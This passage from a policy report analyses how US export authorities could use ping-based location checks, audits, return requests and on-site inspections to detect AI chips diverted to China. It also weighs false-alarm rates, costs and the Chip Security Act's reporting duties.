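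Each of those replies includes only about 2 milliseconds of excess delay, so the example assumes unusually direct routes. If the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the circles' overlap would also include parts of Vietnam and Taiwan, and investigators would have to rule out a radio or satellite link. But a slow network can't cause this result, because delay only enlarges the region. Before acting, and without warning the owner, BIS should spend a few hours checking for a mistyped serial number, a landmark server with the wrong position, and a licence that allows the chip to be in China.

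One weakness of the rule is that the most convincing signals will mostly catch careless smugglers. Anyone who holds back the chip's replies can turn a conflict into an open result, so a competent smuggler's chips will produce the weakest signals, as will thousands of legitimate chips. BIS could address this by opening a full inquiry into a random sample of the persistent open cases, say one in 20. These inquiries would also give BIS its first real estimate of how many open results come from diverted chips.

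### What should change a case's priority

Some facts about a case change the chance that the chip is diverted before anyone measures anything. In odds form, the calculation is

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of diverted chips flagged}}{\text{share of honest chips flagged}}.$$

With the assumed rates, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.02, or 45.

| Chance of diversion before the flag | Chance after it |
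|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 83% |

A new reseller belongs nearer the bottom of the table than a company with a long record of confirmed sites, because smugglers usually rely on firms that appear, import chips and vanish. But well-known companies shouldn't be exempt from inquiry, as the indictment of people at Super Micro suggests.

*Nearness to a border* affects the fraction instead. If 60% of honest chips in Hanoi give open results, the fraction falls from 45 to 1.5, and a flag raises a 1% chance of diversion only to about 1.5%. An open result near a border is therefore a poor reason to start an inquiry, even though diversion may be easier there. But Mark Dalton warns in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), published by the Washington think tank R Street Institute, that countries could deliberately put smuggled chips in areas where the estimate is ambiguous. So BIS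 shouldn't ignore these places, but it needs evidence there that doesn't come from delays, such as authenticated satellite positioning.

The more chips a case involves, the more is at stake. A case with eight chips and a 50% chance of diversion means four diverted chips on average. A case with 5,000 chips and a 5% chance means 250, so it should come first even though the owner is probably innocent.

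A *pending transfer* can make an inquiry more or less urgent. If the owner has announced a move from Johor to Kuala Lumpur, a few days without attestations are expected, and BIS can wait for the arrival date. If the owner is about to sell the chips, BIS should inquire before the sale, while one company still has both the chips and the records. The most urgent case is a buyer with an unresolved mismatch and another licence application pending, because BIS can still stop the new shipment.

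### Red flags and the duty to inquire

Exporters already have a legal duty that resembles the graded rule. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists *red flags*, which are signs that a buyer may be planning an unauthorised use. Avellar and Grunewald give the examples of an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs and a request for a configuration that wouldn't suit the declared location. When there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire before going ahead. It also mustn't "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

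The duty matters because a seller's responsibility for a resale depends on what it knew, and a location mismatch could add to that knowledge. Suppose a server builder can see that 400 of a customer's 500 chips disappeared from their declared site in March, and the customer orders another 500 in May. This would very likely be a red flag. A seller that stopped collecting location records to avoid finding out might also be self-blinding. Both points are inferences from the general guidance that Avellar and Grunewald describe, and they mention no rule specific to location checks.

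The guidance would be difficult to apply to weak signals. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a customer with 10,000 chips would get about 200 false alarms in an average round of checks. If each counted as a red flag, exporters would have to question every large customer before every sale, and would probably resort to a form letter. BIS could avoid this by stating that a single open result isn't a red flag but an unexplained loss of confirmation is. The duty also applies to the next transaction, so it wouldn't make a seller investigate chips sold to a customer who never orders again, such as a shell company that disappears after one shipment.

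### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447 in the House, would give BIS a legal basis for location checks. Its reporting duty has changed since a bipartisan group introduced it in May 2025. The original would have required chipmakers to report "credible information" about potential diversion, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a rewritten version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by the blogger Laiba Rehman, who supports the bill, quotes the new wording and compares its deadlines with the old ones. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered another version for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

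| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What triggers a report | "Credible information" about potential diversion | Mechanisms "fail to confirm" that there was no illegal diversion | Same as March |
| Is the reporting duty certain? | Yes | Yes, the final rule must include it | No, the final rule "may include" it |

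The March and June texts both require each exported chip to have a *chip security mechanism* that makes it possible to verify reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted it. The June text names these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the user's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
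- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism or combination that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has happened

Commerce chooses the verification method, so the bill could become law without requiring pings. CAIS Action Fund presents this choice as an answer to trade associations that say many data centres have no outside network connection. A chip in such a data centre could not reply to a landmark server, but an auditor could count it.

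The bill covers only diversion to a *destination of concern*, which the June text defines as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. A chip licensed for Johor but found in Singapore would be away from its declared site, but it wouldn't count unless Commerce added Singapore. The bill also lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman objects that this record is optional. Without it, BIS might learn that a chip had failed a check but have no declared site to compare with the result.

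If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to give Congress a report on possible mechanisms by 29 July 2027 and proposed regulations by 27 September. The final rule and the requirement itself would be due by the end of 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess improvements and up to two more years to require them. Rehman notes that this could delay better mechanisms until about four years after the act passes, though Commerce can move faster.

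Congress is considering the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by senior senators, would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. By November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still listed the three bills only as possible inclusions.

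On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says his was the last approval the plan needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that the final text could appear within days. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act isn't law, and the final wording of its reporting duty could differ from both the March and June texts.

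### Does an open result meet the reporting standard?

Read literally, the "fail to confirm" standard covers an open result, because a measurement whose region includes both the declared site and part of China fails to confirm that the chip isn't in China. The table applies this wording to chips from earlier examples, assuming that pings are the only mechanism in use.

| Chip | Result | Report on a literal reading? |
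|---|---|---|
| In Tokyo as declared | Agrees, once BIS disregards North Korea and the Russian coast | No |
| Declared in Tokyo, moved to Sydney | Conflict, but China is ruled out | No |
| Declared in Tokyo, smuggled to Shanghai | Open | Yes |
| In Kuala Lumpur as declared, with traffic through Hong Kong | Open | Yes |
| In a warehouse, not yet installed | No reply | Probably |

This is a sensible standard for catching diversion because it covers the Shanghai chip, which the older "credible information" standard probably wouldn't have. A 48-millisecond reply from a chip declared to be in Tokyo is credible information only about a slow connection, so a company could reasonably have chosen not to report it.

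The drawback is that companies have to report the Kuala Lumpur chip on the same terms. If open results were as common as in the VPN survey, companies would have to report nearly half of all chips, and the base rates would be much worse than in the opening example.

Commerce would have some room to narrow the duty. Both texts direct it to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism, so the final rule could exempt inconclusive results that are resolved within a week. Companies might also combine mechanisms. If an auditor has just counted the Kuala Lumpur chips, one could argue that the mechanisms together have confirmed their location even though the pings did not. The June text also lets Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and by party, so it could require pings in Frankfurt and audits in Hanoi, where pings would rarely be conclusive.

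A rule requiring one report per site, with the number of chips and the date of the last clear result, would suit the graded approach well. BIS would get the persistent open cases without 1,000 copies of each. The June text's "may include" is more worrying, because it would let Commerce omit the reporting duty altogether. Companies would then decide which open results to report to BIS, and they have a commercial reason to report few of them.

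### How strict to be

A stricter rule finds more diverted chips but also triggers more inquiries into honest owners. Suppose BIS can choose between two rules for the 100,000 chips. The strict rule has the original 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate. The lenient rule requires stronger evidence, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but also lowers the detection rate to 60%.

| | Strict | Lenient |
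|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Diverted chips missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest chips flagged | 1,980 | 99 |

The strict rule finds 300 more diverted chips at the price of 1,881 more false alarms, or about six for each extra chip found.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what an inquiry costs. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to add work for ten full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each (CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026)). If one employee could close 100 simple inquiries a year, each would cost BIS $2,400, and the extra false alarms would cost about $4.5 million. CAIS Action Fund values the roughly 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5–7 billion. That is roughly $43,000 per chip, so the 300 extra chips are worth about $13 million. On these figures, the strict rule is worth it unless each false alarm costs the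 owner more than about $4,500.

That comparison leaves out a lot on both sides. Finding a diverted chip doesn't bring it back, so the benefit comes mainly from stopping later shipments. But the United States restricts these chips because of what the wrong users could do with them, which the price doesn't measure. Grouping mismatches by site would also make false alarms take much less work to resolve, because one phone call may explain 1,000 of them.

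Staff could be a tighter limit than money. If ten people each closed 100 cases a year, they could handle 1,000. That would cover the 699 flags the lenient rule produces, but the strict rule produces 2,880, which would require 29 people if BIS handled each chip separately. The ten employees in CBO's estimate would also have to finish the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in 2027 would close the agency's resource gap, and they prefer methods that leave much of the work to companies and outside auditors.

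Supporters of strict checks can defend them without claiming that they catch everyone. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when a skilled smuggler can still get round it. Under the graded rule, a smuggler who delays the chip's replies would have to invent a network problem, keep the story consistent for months and risk being selected for a random inquiry. A large operation might manage this, but a small reseller might not.

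The burden on honest buyers would be harder to measure. They have to open firewalls, answer questions and file notices, and a delayed licence can leave a finished hall empty. CBO estimates that the act's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That figure covers only companies that have to supply information but don't need an export licence, because licence conditions don't count as mandates under the law CBO applies.

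Buyers who find the checks too troublesome may go elsewhere. CAIS Action Fund quotes a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, as saying that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. It replies that the alternative is to block sales to whole regions, which loses more customers. The November rule partly supports this reply, since it made most buyers in five countries apply for licences because of the risk of diversion. The June text would have Commerce recommend whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries. A buyer in Johor might accept a few false alarms in return for a faster licence, but would have little reason to otherwise.

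Dalton's main objection is that adding a network path to the protected part of a chip could expose the data it processes, and that attackers could also target the landmark servers. CAIS Action Fund answers that the check would use signing features that chips already have and would never see customers' work. This dispute matters more to whether BIS should have the checks than to where it sets the threshold. But an attack on a landmark server could slow the replies of every correctly declared chip nearby, so if BIS punished companies for a single open result, an attacker could easily cause trouble for a competitor.

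The case for leniency is strongest when a failed check has automatic consequences. IAPS suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failing, but only once thorough tests have shown that the system is accurate and secure. At a 2% false-alarm rate, that would disable 1,980 correctly declared chips among the 100,000, possibly including two whole halls in the middle of a customer's work. The June text wouldn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's performance. BIS can therefore be fairly strict about asking questions, as long as an owner never has to do more about an unanswered ping than answer them.

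## How an inquiry settles a mismatch

An inquiry has to find out what caused a mismatch, and it makes sense to start with the checks that require no travel. Suppose a company's filing lists 125 servers, with 1,000 B200 chips, in a hall in Kuala Lumpur. Until the end of March, the chips reply to the landmark server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds. They then stop replying for two days, and afterwards every reply takes 51 milliseconds, so the feasible region now includes nearly all of China.

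The mismatch has at least three possible causes. The company may have switched to a network provider that routes traffic through Hong Kong. It may have moved the servers to its hall in Mumbai, which its licence also covers, and forgotten to file the new address. Or it may have sold them to a buyer in Shenzhen.

Avellar and Grunewald describe checks that could be running within about a year, and rate how effective each would be. Depending on the check, BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry it out. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no accreditation system exists yet.

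| Check | Who could do it | Cost | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New delay measurements | Exporter or user, at BIS's request | Almost nothing once the landmark servers exist | High |
| Shipping and warehouse records | BIS, exporter or auditor | Staff time, partly automated | Low |
| Live video walkthrough | BIS or auditor | Staff time at both ends | Medium |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor | About $200 a chip, plus large fixed costs | High |
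| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | Travel and staff time | High |

### Checks that need no visit

BIS can first have other landmark servers measure how long the chips take to reply. If a server on the hall's own network gets replies in 1 millisecond, the chips are within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur, and BIS can close the case the same day. If a server in Mumbai gets replies in 2 milliseconds, the chips are near Mumbai and only the filing is wrong. But if replies to every landmark server are slow, BIS has learned nothing new.

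Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a smuggler could use dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic, to make a chip seem closer to a landmark server than it is. A reply over such a line can arrive sooner than a calibrated limit allows, but not sooner than the physical limit allows, so BIS should close a case on a fast reply only if the physical limit rules out China.

Next, BIS or the exporter writes to the owner. The exporter may get a quicker answer because it knows the customer, but it also has an interest in the next sale. The sender should ask what changed at the end of March and request a corrected filing if the chips have moved. This takes a few hours' work and can reveal an unreported move, a forgotten repair notice or a mistyped serial number.

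The owner's word alone is weak evidence, but BIS can test a specific answer. If the company says the chips are in Mumbai, the chips should reply quickly to a landmark server there. If the company blames a new network provider, it can reconnect some of the servers through the old one for an hour. A return to a 3-millisecond response time would clear the chips in those servers, but not the rest of the hall.

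A letter also warns a smuggler that BIS has noticed the mismatch, and the ten days allowed for a reply give the smuggler time to prepare for a visit. BIS should therefore skip the letter if it already has strong reasons to suspect diversion.

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure for shipping and warehouse records, the reviewer first compares the licence with the invoice, purchase order and end-user statement, then checks that the goods moved as declared. They suggest that BIS build an online platform that uses language models for much of the reading. The export filings aren't public, so auditors would need BIS to share them.

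These records are most useful for a site that has never replied, where a warehouse receipt can confirm that the servers are still waiting for delivery. In Kuala Lumpur, BIS needs records of what left the site. A waybill for 125 servers to Mumbai would support the innocent explanation, and a repair depot's receipt could explain a few missing chips. The absence of a waybill to Shenzhen would do little to rule out smuggling, since a smuggler is unlikely to list Shenzhen as the destination. The method also wouldn't cover indirect sales, because tracing every reseller's papers would involve too many companies and governments.

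### A walkthrough by video

In a live walkthrough, the company's staff carry a camera through the hall while an auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can ask them to open a particular rack, show a random sample of serial numbers, or hold up a code the auditor has just given them. The camera should add signed times and coordinates to the video. Afterwards, the auditor compares the racks and serial numbers with the filing.

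A walkthrough can show that the hall is full of servers, which would support the story about the network provider. It can also expose a clerical error, such as serial numbers swapped between two halls. Avellar and Grunewald suggest walkthroughs for following up red flags and for buildings where nobody can install fixed cameras. Fixed cameras would help little in this inquiry, since they would have to be in place before the servers left.

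The main weakness of a video walkthrough is that the auditor sees only what the company sends. Software can now generate a convincing video in real time, and giving the staff unpredictable instructions makes faking harder but doesn't rule it out. The auditor could also have the staff disconnect one server and watch whether its eight chips stop replying to the landmark server. But if the real server were in Shenzhen, somebody there could disconnect it at the same moment. A good walkthrough lowers suspicion, but it shouldn't be enough to close a case in which 1,000 chips may be missing.

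### Sending in randomly chosen chips

A random return request lets staff inspect chips in person, without relying on the network or a camera. The owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office, where staff check each chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back. Requiring a courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS makes it harder to hide where the parcel came from.

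The idea goes back to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which proposed random checks on the whole stock of exported chips. If $m$ of $M$ chips are missing, the number of chips that BIS has to request for a chance $p$ of picking at least one missing chip is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-m/M)}.$$

If 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of 1 million, 229 random requests have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. CNAS wanted that level of confidence every six months, which takes about 460 requests a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

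The same arithmetic works for one hall. The formula treats each pick as independent, which makes little difference to the result unless the sample is a large part of the hall. The last row uses the exact calculation because its sample is that large.

| Chips missing from the 1,000 | Requests for a 90% chance of picking one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 8 (one server) | 250 |

Return requests are therefore good at detecting the sale of a hall's chips but poor at detecting the loss of one server. This fits what Feldgoise told Tavenner is the purpose of enforcement as a whole, to find and disrupt large smuggling rings.

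For the Kuala Lumpur hall, 22 returned chips would support the network explanation better than any number of slow replies. Their return would show that the chips are in Malaysia, but not that they are in the declared building. A missing chip isn't proof of diversion either, because it may have failed or missed the courier. According to CNAS, BIS could next investigate the current and previous owners, visit the site, or issue a temporary denial order if the owner may want to buy more chips.

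Shipping and handling would cost about $200 per request, or $4,400 for 22 requests. Keeping staff ready to receive them would cost far more. CNAS put the fixed costs at about $10.8 million a year, mostly for people in 30 offices. Including those costs, each request would cost nearly $22,000 at 500 requests a year, or about $2,400 at 5,000. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

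A smuggler with a willing courier could plausibly return a few chips within the 48-hour deadline, because Shenzhen is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur. CNAS, however, assumed that shipping chips out of China in time would be too difficult or too easy to detect. BIS could largely close this loophole by having the chips sign a challenge shortly before collection. A chip that replies at noon and is handed to a courier in Kuala Lumpur by 3 pm can't have replied from Shenzhen, even if its reply took 51 milliseconds.

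Staff also have to guard against replicas and swapped serial numbers. This may be why the two main studies disagree about mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, while CSET concluded that mail-in inspections are not currently secure enough. Powering on each returned chip and checking its signature would detect replicas, but every office would need a suitable server.

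### Inspecting the hall

An on-site inspection can settle the most cases, but it takes the most work. The company first sends BIS or the auditor its licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors photograph a random sample of chips, compare them with the list and write a report. They can confirm a clerical error, a broken server or a slow network in one visit. Even a partial list is useful, because inspectors can see whether a building is too small for the number of chips its owner claims to have.

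BIS has few people to carry out inquiries. According to CNAS, BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all controlled goods, not just chips. About a tenth took place before export.

The March text of the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can clear away the evidence. The same objection applies to an inquiry in which a letter and a video call come before the visit.

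The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can go wrong. In March, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The indictment alleges that inspectors were shown non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

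Counting boxes and reading serial numbers can't protect against this. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the identity of the company's representatives, examine labels and check that the equipment works. They would use serial numbers to screen the chips and a signed reply from a powered-on chip to confirm the result.

A chip's reply is much stronger evidence of its location when an inspector collects it on site than when it arrives over the internet. The inspector picks a server, has the staff disconnect it from the network, and sends its chips a new challenge through a local cable. A disconnected server in Kuala Lumpur can't relay the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen unless somebody has hidden a radio link. The test no longer depends on response time, so a chip that takes a full second to sign can still pass.

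The inspector can test a random sample of the servers instead of all of them. If 13 of the 125 were replicas, testing 20 would give a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. At 15 minutes per server, that would take five hours.

Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, which would defeat this test. They propose identifying the chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. An inspector would presumably need an earlier fingerprint of each chip for comparison, so the manufacturer would have to record one before the sale.

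Even a perfect inspection covers only the building that inspectors visit. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. If the Kuala Lumpur racks are empty, the inspectors know the chips are gone, but they still have to find out where they went.

### Diverted chips found per dollar

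CSET has compared pings and inspections as routine methods. It applied its four criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable) to five kinds of method.

| Kind of method | Does it meet all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | No |
| Video inspections | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| Geolocation | Only ping-based checks do, not GPS or network-based methods |

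Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the rejected methods fall short on security, and that some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. A method that falls short of any of them can still help an inquiry, where BIS can check its result against other evidence.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and modelled, for each one, what pings and inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The two may have tied in some, but the result is still strong evidence that inspections are a poor way to search a large stock of chips.

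A likely reason is that inspection costs grow with each new site inspectors have to travel to, while one network of landmark servers can check 100,000 chips or 1 million for a similar price. The size of the network is uncertain. According to the R Street Institute, CSET's report gives a range of 39 to 500 landmark servers, which would cost about $1 million to $12.5 million a year at the IAPS estimate of roughly $25,000 per server.

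Feldgoise's summary doesn't give the assumed rates of smuggling, error or evasion. According to the summary, the model compares cost with expected detections, but false alarms aren't mentioned, so it is unclear whether the cost of pings includes the cost of the inquiries they trigger.

Under the strict rule, BIS would get 2,880 flags from 100,000 chips, and 900 of them would be correct. A simple inquiry into each flagged chip would cost $2,400, or about $6.9 million in total, which is more than a small landmark network costs in a year. Grouping the flags by hall would greatly reduce the total, but a few of the remaining cases would need an inspection, which costs more than a simple inquiry.

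An inspector who finds empty racks has established that the chips are missing, but a slow reply to a ping is only a reason to investigate. If the model counts both as detected chips, it overstates what pings can establish without inspections. This is consistent with CSET's view of inspections as a supplement to pings.

### Closing the case

An inquiry into the Kuala Lumpur hall could end in several ways, and BIS should record which one applies to each chip.

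| Outcome | What BIS records | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Filing corrected | The error and the right entry | Normal checks against the new entry |
| Network exception | The cause of the delay and the evidence for it | Other checks until the route improves |
| Found elsewhere but permitted | The new site and the date of the move | A new declaration, and a warning if the owner should have reported the move |
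| Diversion | The evidence and the last confirmed location | Referral for enforcement |
| Unresolved | The checks that failed to settle it | Review on a fixed date |

A *network exception* means BIS knows why a hall's replies are slow and will stop sending letters about them. A 51-millisecond reply still doesn't count as confirmation, so BIS could request a few chips from the hall every quarter and end the exception when the company changes providers. A landmark server on the right network would often be better.

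When BIS refers a diversion for enforcement, it can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign company. Criminal cases go through the Department of Justice, which has to obtain an indictment and often an extradition, and a shell company may have disappeared by then.

### Adjusting the thresholds

Closed cases would let BIS count how often location checks are wrong about AI chips in real data centres, which no published study has done. Suppose BIS checks 400 halls in a year and opens inquiries into 60. It records 30 network exceptions, corrects 15 filings, finds the chips from 6 halls at other permitted sites, refers 4 cases for enforcement and leaves 5 unresolved.

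The first three outcomes are false alarms, because the chips were where they were allowed to be. These 51 false alarms make up about 13% of the honest halls, or 14% if the unresolved cases also turn out to be false alarms. Between 7% and 15% of the inquiries found diversion. BIS needs the number of halls it checked to calculate the false-alarm rate, so it also has to record the checks that found no mismatch.

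BIS can use the causes to decide what to change. A better form could prevent many of the 15 filing errors, which no delay threshold would affect. For the network cases, BIS can test a different rule on its stored measurements. Suppose it now writes to an owner after seven days of open results, and 16 of the 30 slow networks recovered during the second week. Waiting 14 days would have avoided those 16 inquiries and delayed the 4 real cases by a week. If waiting 28 days would have avoided only 5 more, the extra two weeks are probably not worth it. BIS should make this calculation separately for Hanoi and Frankfurt, since a good threshold for one could be useless in the other.

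Closed cases can't show how many diversions the checks missed, because BIS didn't investigate the other 340 halls. To estimate that number, BIS has to send return requests to a random sample of those halls. Suppose it picks 50, requests enough chips from each to expose a large diversion, and finds nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to 18 of the 340 halls could still have diversions. The checks might then have caught only 4 of 22 diversions, so this result would not justify relaxing the rule.

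The false-alarm rate is also only as reliable as the evidence used to close each case. If BIS accepts a smuggler's letter about a new network provider, it will record a diversion as a false alarm, and the inflated rate will seem to justify a more lenient threshold. A staged inspection would have the same effect. BIS should therefore record which check settled each case. It should also reopen a random sample of the cases it closed without either a signed reply from a chip in front of an inspector or a fast reply from the chip to a trusted landmark server.
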